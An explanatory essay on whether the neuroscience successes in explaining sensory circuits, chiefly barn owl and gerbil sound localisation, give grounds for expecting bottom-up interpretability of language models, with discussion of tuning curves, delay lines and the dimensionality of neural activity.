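# Known variables and single functions: why some sensory circuits were understood from the bottom up, and whether language models can be

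## The argument and the concepts it uses

Systems neuroscience studies how connected groups of nerve cells produce perception and behaviour. Most behaviours are only partly explained, but the explanation is nearly complete for a few sensory systems. In these, researchers can trace the signal from the cells in the sense organ, through one group of cells after another, to what the animal does. The best-known case is the barn owl, which locates prey by sound in the dark.

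Artificial neural networks pose a similar problem. Engineers can read every number inside a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, but still cannot explain how it arrives at most of its answers. How much encouragement they can take from the work on sensory circuits depends on why that work succeeded. One account attributes much of the success to circumstances. The experimenters already knew what quantity the system measured, could vary it at will, and knew the one job for which evolution had shaped the system. On this account, nobody has equivalent knowledge of a language model, so the sensory successes give little reason to expect similar success with language models.

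### Neurons, tuning curves and stimulus spaces

A neuron signals by sending out brief electrical pulses called action potentials, or spikes. Physiologists usually summarize its activity by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. A sensory neuron's firing rate depends on only part of what reaches the animal's senses, and that part is called the neuron's receptive field. In hearing, it might be a range of frequencies and loudnesses. In vision, it is a patch of the visual field. *How Do Neurons Look at the World?* (Solla, 2006) explains that a visual neuron is sensitive to a few specific features within its patch, such as an edge between light and dark.

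To measure a neuron's tuning curve, an experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, θ, presents each value many times, and averages the neuron's firing rate at each. The tuning curve, f(θ), is the plot of average rate against θ. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) gives an example from the cricket, which has a set of four wind-sensitive neurons. Plotted against wind direction, each neuron's rate roughly follows a cosine with the negative values set to zero, and the four peaks sit 90 degrees apart. Anyone who knows these curves can work out the wind direction from the rates. If the wind comes from an angle θ past one neuron's peak, towards its neighbour's, the first neuron fires in proportion to cos θ and the neighbour in proportion to sin θ. The other two stay silent, and the ratio of the two active neurons' rates determines θ.

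Real neurons are noisier than this, and the same wind does not always produce the same firing rate. Butts and Goldman calculated which wind directions a single cricket neuron encodes best, given this noise. At the noise level measured in experiments, these were about 67 degrees to either side of the peak, where the curve is steep and a small shift in direction changes the rate most. With three times the noise, the neuron encoded the peak direction best. They list aspects of the stimulus that θ leaves out among the possible sources of this variability. An experimenter who varies the wrong quantity may therefore mistake the neuron's response to the right one for noise. The right quantity, the one the neuron tracks, is called its relevant variable.

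The stimulus space is the set of inputs an experimenter can present, and its dimension is the number of independent parameters needed to specify one of them. Wind direction alone gives one dimension, and direction with speed gives two. Black-and-white photographs of 100 by 100 pixels give 10,000. Testing ten values of every parameter in every combination takes 10ⁿ presentations for n parameters, which is a thousand for three parameters and ten billion for ten. No one can record from a neuron long enough to present ten billion stimuli. Physiologists have therefore typically used synthetic stimuli that vary only a few parameters of interest, as *Composite receptive fields in the mouse auditory cortex* notes for hearing.

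### Understanding from the bottom up

Bottom-up understanding means explaining what a system does, and how, starting from measurements of its parts and their connections. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with top-down work, in which researchers first define a behaviour and break it into computations, then look for the neural processes that carry them out.

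Measuring everything in a circuit would not be enough to understand it. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, imagine a simulation of a brain circuit that is accurate down to the ion channels. If running it were the only way to predict behaviour, they would be reluctant to say that anyone understood how the behaviour arises. They borrow a test from the physicist Richard Feynman, by which a person understands a theory if they can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. Our account of the cricket's wind neurons easily passes this test, because we can use the cosine rule to predict what the cells will do in a wind that nobody has tried.

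A language model is an artificial neural network trained to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for each token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, to reduce the prediction error, which is the training objective. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recomputes the list at every layer. Activations correspond most closely to neurons' firing rates, and weights to the connections between neurons. Large models have billions of weights and are general-purpose. People use them to translate, write programs or answer medical questions, although nobody specified those tasks when pretraining began.

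### The argument

Set out step by step, the pessimistic account runs as follows.

1. The celebrated explanations of sensory systems had an input variable that was known, low-dimensional and under experimental control.
2. Each of them concerned a system with one evolved function, that is, one effect for which natural selection favoured it.
3. These conditions made the explanations possible.
4. General-purpose language models meet neither condition.
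5. So the sensory successes give little reason to expect the same for language models.

This argument is a reconstruction. No author combines its five statements, and some people who supply one of them have doubts about another.

The stock of success stories comes largely from Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*. They complain that neuroscientists with powerful new tools treat behaviour as an afterthought, and they offer four cases in which the study of behaviour guided the study of neurons:

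- slowness of movement (bradykinesia) in Parkinson's disease;
- sound localisation in birds and mammals;
- the jamming avoidance response of weakly electric fish, which shift the frequency of their electric field when a neighbour's interferes with it;
- motor learning in primates.

In *But What Behavior?*, Froemke (2026) summarises Krakauer and colleagues as saying that these studies were significant because each had a computational theory, which led to the experiments and which the experiments then refined. He adds that most behaviours of humans and other animals have no such formal theory to guide an investigation with quantifiable predictions. If that is right, the four cases are exceptional even among animals.

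Two things about the list weaken its support for the argument. Only two of its four cases, sound localisation and jamming avoidance, are sensory systems in the ordinary sense. And Krakauer and colleagues credit the successes to prior analysis of the behaviour and a hypothesis about the algorithm behind it, without mentioning the dimension of the stimulus or the singleness of the function as reasons. It is reasonable to ask what made such analysis feasible, but the answer in statements 1 and 2 comes from the reconstruction, not from them. They present the four cases as a warning against working from the bottom up alone because, in their account, measurements of cells explained behaviour only after somebody had worked out what to look for.

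The best advocates of Statement 1 are vision researchers. Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, defend bars, points of light and striped gratings against colleagues who wanted to probe the visual cortex with photographs and film. An experimenter can set the parameters of simple stimuli one at a time. The statistics of natural images are complex and poorly understood, so when a neuron responds to a photograph, it is hard to tell which of many correlated properties caused the response. Froemke similarly asks for "parametric control over a few key independent variables" in behavioural experiments. Rust and Movshon allow an exception for higher areas of cortex whose circuitry is unknown, where natural stimuli may be the only way to begin.

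Statement 2 draws on neuroethology, the study of the neural basis of natural behaviour. According to Anderson and Finlay (2014), in *Allocating structure to function*, neuroethologists looked for behaviours essential to survival and under strong selection, such as catching prey or calling a mate. They assumed that each would have its own dedicated circuit, ideally specialised all the way from receptor to motor neuron. Anderson and Finlay criticise this assumption, which they think broke down in virtually every case, even though the research it inspired was very productive. Froemke suggests that behavioural generalists such as rodents and humans may have no definable natural behaviour at all.

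*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) begins by contrasting the code that defines an artificial network with the network after training. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students in a deep learning course come to understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights, all open to inspection, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they understood how it tells a cat from a dog.

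They trace the difference to the world that the network learned from. Where that world is simple, they argue, we should be good at building models. Their example is the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which turns the eyes against the movement of the head so that the image stays still. To a first approximation, eye velocity equals −g times head velocity, with g close to 1, so the model has one input, one output and one number to fit. For a complicated domain such as image recognition, they call it "presumably hopeless" to communicate a working model, because such a model needs mostly particular facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns tend to hold them, and in a famous song they are red. No short rule generates these facts, and people recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and know a good deal about each.

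The contrast fits statement 4 only in part. An image classifier has a single task, which its designers specified in advance, yet Lillicrap and Kording still consider it hopeless to describe compactly because it has to absorb so much detail from the world. Breadth adds to the difficulty, since they expect a system that handles many problems at human level to be harder to compress than one that plays Go, but the difficulty arises even without it. So their paper supports the half of statement 4 about the input variable much better than the half about function. They allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks compactly, and they note that many seemingly impossible things have proved possible. They were writing in 2019, with GPT-2 as their example of a language model. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), explanations still typically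 cover only a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons.

A researcher can feed a language model any text, record every activation and change any weight. Gao and Ganguli observed in 2015 that virtually any experiment was possible on artificial networks, yet the field still lacked a meaningful understanding of them. Statement 1 combines control, advance knowledge of the variable, and assurance that the variable has few dimensions. Researchers have full control over language models but lack the other two.

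Statement 5 matters because people rely on the comparison with brains. Vilas and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as a school of research whose proponents set out to study networks "without a priori theories", taking them apart into the smallest possible elements and working upwards. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find that research on artificial vision networks has followed a path remarkably similar to that of neuroscience, from identifying single interpretable units to asking what those units contribute. If the biological successes depended on special circumstances, following a similar path does not guarantee similar success with artificial networks.

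### Three readings of "made possible"

The argument depends mainly on statement 3, where "made possible" could mean three different things. Here C stands for the two conditions together and E for reaching an explanation.

On the strictest reading, the conditions were necessary, so that without C there is no E, or P(E | not C) = 0. Krakauer and colleagues come close to this when they write that, for the barn owl, a characterisation of the behaviour and a hypothesis about the algorithm were "necessary prerequisites" for identifying the neural circuitry. Elsewhere they qualify the claim, writing that without such analysis the explanations would have been hard to reach, "indeed perhaps impossible", and that behavioural work should come first "for the most part". If the strict reading is right and language models do lack the conditions, a bottom-up explanation of them is impossible however good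 the tools, which is a stronger result than statement 5. But this reading is also the easiest to refute, because one system that researchers explained without knowing its variable or its function beforehand would be enough.

One could also take the conditions to be sufficient, so that P(E | C) = 1. If language models lack the conditions, this reading implies nothing about whether they can be explained. It does bear on whether researchers could pick out one narrow task inside a general model, with a variable they can name, and expect to explain how the model does it. Two examples give reason for caution. Lillicrap and Kording's image classifier has only one task, yet they think it resists explanation. If they are right, a single function is not enough by itself. A controlled stimulus is not enough by itself either. After researchers had experimented with simple stimuli for some 40 years, Rust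 and Movshon could describe a good general model of neurons in the primary visual cortex, but they acknowledged that no one could yet fit the whole model to an individual cell. Neither example shows whether an explanation follows when both conditions hold.

The weakest reading is that the conditions were helpful but not indispensable. They made an explanation more likely, or brought it sooner: P(E | C) > P(E | not C) > 0. On this reading, the argument gives a modest result. The successes in statement 1 all come from systems where C held, so they are evidence about P(E | C) but give almost no information about P(E | not C). Evidence for optimism about language models would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from results on the models themselves. How pessimistic one should be depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which can't be estimated from successes alone, and Krakauer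 and colleagues chose their cases because they had gone well. An estimate also needs systems that met both conditions but that researchers still failed to explain, and systems that were explained although nobody knew in advance what they were measuring or what they were for.

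## How the barn owl locates a sound: a case that meets both conditions

The barn owl hunts mostly at night and can catch a mouse it cannot see. In experiments published in 1971, Roger Payne released owls in a completely dark room, and they struck mice rustling across the floor. They also struck a wad of paper dragged along the ground. The paper had neither the smell nor the warmth of a mouse, so the owls must have been aiming at the noise. Researchers often use the barn owl to study how animals locate the sounds of prey, in keeping with neuroethology's habit of choosing the species best adapted to the behaviour in question (Beetz, 2024, *A perspective on neuroethology*).

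An owl's eyes barely move in their sockets, so it turns its whole head to face a sound. In 1979 Eric Knudsen, Gary Blasdel and Masakazu Konishi measured how accurately it does this. They fixed a small coil of wire to the owl's head, placed the bird in a magnetic field and worked out where the head was pointing from the current in the coil. The sounds stopped before the head began to move, so the owl could not correct its aim by listening as it turned. Its errors were smallest for sounds from roughly straight ahead. In *Microseconds Matter* (2010), Carr and MacLeod put the resolution of both owls and humans at about 2 degrees.

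Knowing the evolved function helped experimenters choose what to measure. An owl needs a mouse's direction to land on it, so they measured the direction in which the owl located a sound, as one horizontal and one vertical angle, and compared these with the position of a loudspeaker. But they could not infer from the owl's need to catch mice which physical quantity it was using.

### Two cues for two angles

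A sound from the right reaches the right ear first, and a high-pitched one is also louder there because the head partly blocks it from reaching the left ear. In most animals, these differences in timing and loudness mainly indicate horizontal direction. The barn owl's left ear opening, however, sits higher on the head and points downwards, while the right one sits lower and points upwards. High-pitched sounds from below are therefore louder in the left ear, and those from above are louder in the right.

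Knudsen and Konishi tested what this asymmetry does by plugging one ear at a time. The owl aimed too high with its left ear plugged and too low with its right ear plugged, but its horizontal errors were much smaller. This suggested that the owl uses the difference in loudness between its ears to judge elevation, and probably uses the difference in arrival time to judge horizontal direction.

Moving a loudspeaker usually changes both cues, so in the early 1980s Andrew Moiseff and Konishi fitted small earphones into the owl's ear canals to vary each cue separately. Delaying the sound in one ear changes only the time difference, and turning it down in one ear changes only the loudness difference. When the sound reached the right ear first, the owl turned to the right, although there was no sound source in that direction, and it turned further as the delay grew. In later experiments, Moiseff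 varied both differences and found that the time difference largely set the horizontal angle of the turn and the loudness difference the vertical angle.

The experimenters now had two relevant variables and could control each separately. Testing every combination of 20 values of each means playing 400 sounds, which is feasible while an electrode stays in place beside a cell.

Humans also locate sounds in elevation, but they use a different cue. Froemke describes an experiment by Hofman and colleagues in which four adults wore silicone moulds in their outer ears for six weeks. At first the moulds badly impaired their judgement of elevation, but not of horizontal direction. The volunteers recovered over several weeks without training, and removing the moulds caused no new deficit. Humans evidently judge elevation from the way the shape of the outer ear alters the loudness of different frequencies,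 which depends on where a sound comes from. Owls and people therefore perform the same task with different variables, and knowing the task was not enough to identify the ones the owl uses.

### From an angle to microseconds

The horizontal cue is called the interaural time difference, and it follows from geometry. Picture two ears a distance *D* apart and a sound source far enough away that its waves arrive as flat fronts. If the source is at an angle θ from straight ahead, the wave travels an extra distance *D* sin θ to reach the far ear. At a speed of sound *c*, this takes a time τ, so

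τ = (*D*/*c*) sin θ.

*Estimating speaker direction on a humanoid robot with binaural acoustic signals* uses the same right-angled triangle for a robot with two microphones. An owl's ears are very roughly 5 centimetres apart, and sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so *D*/*c* is 147 microseconds (millionths of a second). A sound 30 degrees to the right reaches the right ear about 74 microseconds before the left, and a sound 2 degrees to the right reaches it about 5 microseconds before. For a human head 17.5 centimetres wide, the difference at 2 degrees is about 18 microseconds. Carr and MacLeod point out that a bigger head makes the task easier because the time difference per degree is larger. They also note that a single action potential can last a millisecond or more, about 200 times the difference the owl has to resolve.

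The formula also predicts that accuracy declines towards the side. Close to straight ahead, each degree changes the time difference between the owl's ears by 2.6 microseconds, but at 60 degrees the change is only half as large. *Modelling of Human Low Frequency Sound Localization Acuity* concludes that, for people, large time differences are more common than small ones if sounds are equally likely to come from any angle, because many angles near the side produce almost the same difference.

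In reality the sound has to bend around the head. Treating the head as a sphere of radius *r* and following the path around its surface gives

τ = (*r*/*c*)(θ + sin θ),

with θ in radians. A sound directly to one side then produces 189 microseconds in the owl and 662 in the human. Carr and MacLeod give about 600 microseconds as the useful range for humans. Even the sphere formula is an approximation. *Anatomical limits on interaural time differences* uses the exact solution for sound waves scattering off a rigid sphere, in which the time difference also depends on frequency. Distance matters very little, since a source 2 metres away gives nearly the same time difference as one infinitely far off.

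With only a ruler and some physics, an experimenter could list the time differences between the two ears that an owl might encounter, to within some tens of microseconds, before recording from any cell.

### Jeffress's proposal

In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could measure the difference between a sound's arrival times at the two ears. Its delay lines were axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's spikes) of different lengths, so signals took different times to travel along them. The axons led to a row of coincidence detectors, cells that fire most when spikes from the two ears reach them at the same moment.

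Suppose a sound reaches the left ear at time *t*<sub>L</sub> and the right ear at *t*<sub>R</sub>, and its signals then take times *a* and *b* to travel from the left and right ears to a particular cell. The signals coincide when *t*<sub>L</sub> + *a* = *t*<sub>R</sub> + *b*, or

*t*<sub>L</sub> − *t*<sub>R</sub> = *b* − *a*.

The left-hand side is the interaural time difference, and the wiring fixes the right-hand side. A cell with a longer route from the right ear than from the left therefore responds best to sounds on the right, because the right ear's signal starts earlier but takes longer, so the two signals arrive together. If *b* − *a* changes steadily along the row, each cell has its own preferred direction, and the position of the most active cell indicates to the rest of the brain where the sound came from. Neuroscientists call this a place code.

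Suppose signals enter the row from opposite ends and travel along the two sets of axons at 5 metres per second. Moving 1 millimetre along the row makes one route 1 millimetre longer and the other 1 millimetre shorter, which changes *b* − *a* by 400 microseconds. The owl's full range, from 189 microseconds on one side to 189 on the other, would therefore fit into a row just under 1 millimetre long.

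Jeffress could write down this condition because he knew which quantity the circuit had to measure. He did not need to know what the circuit had evolved to do in any particular animal, and he had no recordings from cells of this kind. His proposal gave anatomists a specific structure to look for, in which axons with graded delays arrive from both sides at cells that respond when the two signals coincide. He did not know whether any animal had this structure.

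### What the electrodes found

Konishi's group started at the far end of the pathway, in the midbrain. In 1978 Knudsen and Konishi reported recording from neurons there while they moved a loudspeaker around the owl in an echo-free chamber. Some neurons fired only when the loudspeaker was in a particular region of space, even when the loudness changed. Neighbouring neurons responded to neighbouring regions, so together they formed a map of the space around the owl, with extra cells for the area in front of its face.

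The owl's brain must compute its map of sound direction, because the inner ear sorts sound by frequency, not by direction. Knowing that the circuit locates sounds gave Knudsen and Konishi a reason to move a loudspeaker around the bird instead of only playing tones from a fixed position. They found the map by recording from neurons, and did not need to know that time and loudness were the cues.

The next step required knowing the variables. Using earphones, Moiseff and Konishi found that a midbrain cell of this type responded to a particular combination of time difference and loudness difference, which corresponded to the cell's region of space. Terry Takahashi, Moiseff and Konishi then used a local anaesthetic to trace where the two kinds of tuning came from. Fibres from the owl's ear divide and feed two separate groups of cells in the brainstem. Numbing one group disturbed the midbrain cells'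 tuning to time difference but left their tuning to loudness difference intact, and numbing the other group had the opposite effect. An experiment that varied only the position of a loudspeaker could not have revealed these two pathways.

Cells in the timing pathway fire at a consistent point in the sound wave's cycle, which physiologists call phase locking. In the barn owl they do this for sounds of several thousand cycles per second. Carr and MacLeod describe how the synapses, the contacts between neurons, preserve this precision by working unusually fast. Around 1990 Catherine Carr and Konishi recorded from individual axons in this pathway and injected them with a dye to trace their routes. The axons from the two ears entered a layer of cells from opposite surfaces and crossed it in opposite directions, and the spikes arrived later the further they had travelled. Cells within the layer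 responded most when the inputs from the two ears arrived together. This circuit was very close to the one Jeffress had drawn four decades earlier.

Jeffress assumed that the paths from the two ears were equal in length, but Carr and MacLeod report that in birds and mammals the path from the opposite ear is much longer. In owls and chickens, differences in conduction speed appear to compensate for the gross difference in length. Conduction speed depends on the thickness of the axon and the spacing of the gaps in its insulating sheath.

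Coincidence detection also involves more than adding up inputs. A cell that only summed them would respond the same way to one spike from each ear as to two spikes from one ear. Real cells fire less when the two ears' signals are badly out of step than when only one ear receives sound. Carr and MacLeod attribute this partly to anatomy, since the two ears' inputs arrive on different branches of the cell. Another cause is a potassium current that switches on at small voltages and drains away input that arrives at the wrong moment. Recordings from the cells revealed this current, which the geometry of the head and the owl's diet would not have suggested.

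### Why one frequency is not enough

A phase-locked cell fires at a particular point in the cycle of a sound wave, and every cycle of a pure tone is identical. Carr and MacLeod note that when experimenters play pure tones, the tuning curve for time difference has several peaks, spaced one cycle apart.

When an owl hears a tone of 6,000 cycles per second, the match between its ears can fit more than one direction. Each cycle lasts 167 microseconds, so a tone that reaches the right ear 50 microseconds early produces the same match as one that reaches the left ear 117 microseconds early. Both delays are within the owl's range. The first corresponds to a source about 20 degrees to the right, and the second to one nearly 50 degrees to the left.

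A second frequency resolves the ambiguity. At 5,000 cycles per second, each cycle lasts 200 microseconds, so the right ear could be leading by 50 microseconds or the left ear by 150. Only the 50-microsecond lead is also possible at the first frequency. The rustle of a mouse contains many frequencies, and the true time difference fits all of them, while the false ones change with frequency.

Konishi's group found that cells early in the pathway respond to a narrow band of frequencies and have the same ambiguity, while cells in the midbrain map combine many bands and have one main peak. Consistent with this, the owl sometimes turns towards a phantom source when it hears narrow-band noise, but not when the band is wide enough. Arithmetic was enough to predict the ambiguity and to show that combining frequencies would remove it, but finding where in the brain they are combined required recordings.

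Researchers also had to find out by experiment how the midbrain combines time and loudness, because addition would have been as reasonable a guess as multiplication. In 2001 José Luis Peña and Konishi recorded the voltage inside cells of the map and found that the response to the two cues together was close to the product of the responses to each. A cell that multiplies stays almost silent if either cue is wrong for it.

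By this stage, researchers understood the owl's circuit from the bottom up, in the sense used here. They could explain how its axons and synapses produce a turn of the head, and could make predictions for time differences that nobody had tested. They had mostly worked in the other direction, though, from behaviour to the map and then to the delay lines.

### The same variable in a gerbil

The gerbil also uses interaural time differences to locate sounds. Its head is much smaller, and Sierksma and Borst (2024), in *Developmental fine-tuning of medial superior olive neurons*, give the maximum time difference as about 130 microseconds. Behavioural tests show that gerbils can reliably detect time differences in sounds between 750 and 2,000 cycles per second. Experimenters know the variable and can control it with earphones as well as they can in the owl.

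According to *The Neural Code for Auditory Space* (Harper, Scott and colleagues, 2014), the Jeffress model was also the standard account of how mammals locate sounds for half a century. Recordings from small mammals then showed that many cells tuned to low frequencies respond most strongly to time differences larger than the animal's head can produce. In a Jeffress-type map, such cells would represent directions that do not exist. Carr and MacLeod credit a 2001 paper by McAlpine, Jiang and Palmer with forcing the reassessment of the model.

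This is less odd given how long a cycle lasts at low frequencies. At 750 cycles per second, one cycle lasts 1,333 microseconds, so the gerbil's maximum time difference of 130 microseconds is only about a tenth of a cycle. Suppose a cell's firing rate follows a cosine, rising from zero to its maximum and back over one cycle. If its peak is at zero time difference, moving the sound from straight ahead to the far side reduces its firing by only 9 per cent. If the peak is instead a quarter of a cycle away, at 333 microseconds, it is well outside the range possible for the gerbil's head. But as the sound moves from one side of the animal to the other, the firing rate climbs from 21 to 79 per cent of its maximum. The second cell carries far more information about direction, even though no natural sound brings it to its peak.

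The rival account is a slope code, in which the brain uses how strongly cells fire instead of which cell fires most. Each side of the brainstem has a group of coincidence detectors, in a structure called the medial superior olive, and each group generally responds more strongly as a sound moves towards the opposite side. *Extraction of Inter-Aural Time Differences Using a Spiking Neuron Network Model* (Encke and Hemmert, 2018) describes a version called the hemispheric opponent-channel code, in which the difference between the two groups' responses represents the time difference between the ears. This code needs no map and no row of graded delays.

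The owl's situation is different because it listens at high frequencies. At 6,000 cycles per second, its range of time differences spans more than two full cycles, so the peaks are narrow compared with the range and can mark a direction precisely. Harper and colleagues argue that the best code depends on sound frequency and head size, and that animals' brains use that code. If so, the owl and the gerbil solve the same problem under different physical limits. But Carr and MacLeod say that birds have maps built from delay lines even for low-frequency sounds, so ancestry may matter as well as efficiency.

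The two codes are not entirely exclusive. Both depend on coincidence detection, and Carr and MacLeod think barn owls use both the peaks and the slopes of their tuning curves. The choice between peaks and slopes may also depend on noise, as in the calculation for the cricket's wind-sensitive cells. *Frequency-Invariant Representation of Interaural Time Differences in Mammals* reports a similar result for 153 cells from a later stage of the gerbil's pathway. Codes that relied on peaks carried more information when noise was high, and both peaks and slopes were useful when noise was low or moderate.

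### Where the gerbil's delays come from

Gerbil cells that prefer sounds from the opposite side must receive the opposite ear's signal late, and researchers also disagree about what delays it. In *Asymmetric Excitatory Synaptic Dynamics Underlie Interaural Time Difference Processing*, Jercog, Svirskis and colleagues (2010) cut slices of gerbil brainstem that kept the pathways from both sides intact and stimulated each pathway at the same point. In 54 cells, the signal from the opposite side peaked on average 573 microseconds later than the signal from the near side. The measured preference was for a time difference of about 100 microseconds. If it depended only on the peaks coinciding, it would have been about 580 microseconds, more than four times what a gerbil's head can produce.

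Jercog and colleagues explain the mismatch by the shape of the signals. The current from the near side rises more steeply, at 1.04 nanoamperes per millisecond against 0.62 for the far side. The potassium current described above suppresses slowly rising inputs, so a pair of signals is more likely to trigger a spike if the steep one arrives first. In their computer model, this shifted the preferred time difference enough to offset the longer route. Carr and MacLeod are cautious about both the measured delay and the difference in steepness. A warm, living brain conducts faster than a slice at 32 degrees Celsius, so the true delay would be shorter. They also suspect that the slower rise reflects the position of the electrodes, because signals that travel further have more time to spread out.

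Inhibition is the other candidate. When Jercog and colleagues blocked inhibitory synapses with the drug strychnine, the average preferred time difference moved from 105 microseconds with the opposite ear leading to 62 microseconds with the near ear leading. This suggests that inhibition pushes the cells' tuning towards the opposite side. Strychnine also shifted the tuning in earlier experiments on living animals, but Sierksma and Borst think the drug was probably acting on a different set of channels in those experiments. They think inhibition is unlikely to play a clear part in setting the tuning during development, but say more drug experiments are needed to settle the question.

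In their own recordings from living gerbils, the tuning appeared to change with age. At about three weeks old, the cells preferred an average time difference of 280 microseconds, far outside the natural range. In adults the average was 40 microseconds, and 65 per cent of cells peaked within the range. A simulated learning rule that strengthens inputs arriving just before a cell fires could reproduce the change. It worked less well for low-frequency cells and would leave many of them tuned to time differences outside the natural range. Sierksma and Borst conclude that the adult gerbil has no map but a hybrid code, which uses slopes at low frequencies and peaks at high ones. They acknowledge that nobody has yet observed the learning rule in these cells.

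Part of the trouble is that the first binaural cells in mammals are particularly difficult to record cleanly in living animals, because their spikes are often smaller than 10 millivolts at the cell body (Keine and Englitz, 2025, *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem*). Much of the evidence about mammals therefore comes from the midbrain, further along the pathway, and researchers have had to infer from it what the first binaural cells do.

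The gerbil counts against the idea that knowing the variable is enough to explain a circuit. For decades, researchers studying the gerbil have known the right variable, controlled it precisely and had a ready-made hypothesis, yet they still disagree about both the code and the origin of the delays. The hypothesis may have held them back for a time, because it led them to look for a map.

It is less certain whether the gerbil also meets the condition of a single function. Leibold and Groß (2025), in *A mammalian inferior colliculus model for sound source separation*, state that delay lines have not been found in the mammalian circuit, although Jercog and colleagues wrote in 2010 that there was evidence for them in both birds and mammals. In Leibold and Groß's model, which has no row of delays, each midbrain cell adds a signal from the medial superior olive to one from the neighbouring lateral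 superior olive. Changing the relative strength of these signals changes the time difference to which the cell responds best. A single delay between the signals, of about 0.3 of a cycle, works for heads the size of a gerbil's, a cat's and a human's.

Leibold and Groß designed the model to pick out one sound from a mixture, such as a voice in a noisy room, and the tuning to direction emerged as a side effect. If they are right, this stage of the mammalian pathway does more than locate sounds. The lateral superior olive, best known for comparing loudness, also has a broader role. In *Glycinergic axonal inhibition subserves acute spatial sensitivity*, Franken, Bondy and colleagues (2021) found that its cells in gerbils are extremely sensitive to time differences. They were investigating sudden sounds like those of a moving animal, which help predators and prey locate each other.

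## Low-dimensional stimulus spaces: what they make visible and what they hide

The direction of a sound can be described with two numbers, which the owl's ears turn into two cues. For most senses, the number of quantities involved is harder to determine, partly because "dimension" can mean several different counts. For example, if an experimenter shows a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes, on a screen of 100 by 100 pixels and changes only its angle, the stimulus has 10,000 dimensions if we count pixels but one if we count the quantities that vary.

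The physical input has 10,000 dimensions, one for each pixel, but the stimulus space has only one, the angle of the grating. The experimenter cannot tell from the stimuli alone how many quantities the neurons respond to. A neuron may also respond to the width of the stripes, their contrast and whatever surrounds the grating, but the experiment cannot reveal these effects if those features stay the same.

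Images that differ in only one parameter can still span many pixel dimensions. Rotating a grating, for example, changes thousands of pixels, and the resulting images trace a curved path through pixel space. Researchers measure this spread with principal component analysis, which finds the pattern of pixels that accounts for the most variance, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* applied this method to three films. Accounting for 90 per cent of the variance took 24 patterns for gratings, 64 for natural scenes and 459 for random flicker. Flicker needed about seven times as many patterns as natural scenes, so the number of pixel dimensions is a poor guide to how much there is to see in a film.

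Physiologists count dimensions in neural activity in much the same way. They treat each neuron's firing rate as one axis, so the activity of 1,000 neurons at a given moment is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, distinguishes three numbers that his colleagues often confuse:

- the ambient dimension, which is the number of recorded neurons;
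- the embedding dimension, the number of straight axes needed to capture the activity that actually occurs;
- the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent variables needed to say where on the occupied surface the activity lies.

His illustration is an origami crane. The sheet of paper is intrinsically two-dimensional, but the folded bird takes up three dimensions. The folded shape shows where the wings are, but the sheet has to be unfolded before anyone can read the text on it.

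Grid cells, which help represent an animal's position, show the same thing in rats. Activity recorded from more than 100 of these cells lay mostly within about six embedding dimensions, although the floor the rats were exploring has only two. Within those six dimensions, the activity lay on the surface of a ring doughnut, which is intrinsically two-dimensional. Perich regards all three answers as valid and thinks that arguments over whether a brain area is "really" high- or low-dimensional distract from what its neurons compute.

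The responses of the primary visual cortex to gratings are a simpler example. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) describes them as lying on a ring, where the grating's angle determines the position. A ring has an intrinsic dimension of one, but it can bend through any number of embedding dimensions.

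In the first statement of the pessimistic argument, a "low-dimensional" input variable must mean one with few parameters. The owl's midbrain map represents two parameters, but its activity should spread over many embedding dimensions. Each cell fires only for a small region of space, so two distant sounds activate almost entirely different cells. The map is simple to explain because two variables determine which cells fire.

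### Neuronal task complexity

Gao and Ganguli asked why recordings from hundreds of neurons so often have only a few embedding dimensions. Their answer is that a quantity they call neuronal task complexity (NTC) limits how many dimensions the activity can have, given the task and how smoothly the neurons respond to it. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) works out this answer in full.

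Imagine a monkey reaching for a target. The reach lasts a time *T*, and the pattern of activity across the neurons needs a time of about τ to change appreciably. If *T* is five times τ, the activity has time for only about five substantially different patterns, however many neurons take part. The same reasoning applies to any parameter of a task. For a task with *K* parameters, where *L*<sub>k</sub> is the range of parameter *k* and λ<sub>k</sub> is the distance over which activity changes appreciably,

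NTC = (2/π)<sup>*K*/2</sup> × (*L*<sub>1</sub>/λ<sub>1</sub>) × (*L*<sub>2</sub>/λ<sub>2</sub>) × … × (*L*<sub>K</sub>/λ<sub>K</sub>).

Each parameter therefore contributes a factor of about 0.8 *L*/λ. The experimenter chooses the ranges, while the λs depend on the neurons.

To state the limit exactly, Gao and colleagues need a measure of embedding dimension that does not rest on an arbitrary cut-off such as 90 per cent. They use the participation ratio. If the principal components have variances μ<sub>1</sub>, μ<sub>2</sub> and so on, then

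*D* = (μ<sub>1</sub> + μ<sub>2</sub> + …)² / (μ<sub>1</sub>² + μ<sub>2</sub>² + …).

If all the variance is in one component, *D* is 1. If ten components share it equally, *D* is 10. Variances of 6, 3 and 1 give 100/46, or about 2.2. Gao and colleagues prove that for activity averaged over repeated trials,

*D* ≤ min(*M*, NTC),

where *M* is the number of recorded neurons.

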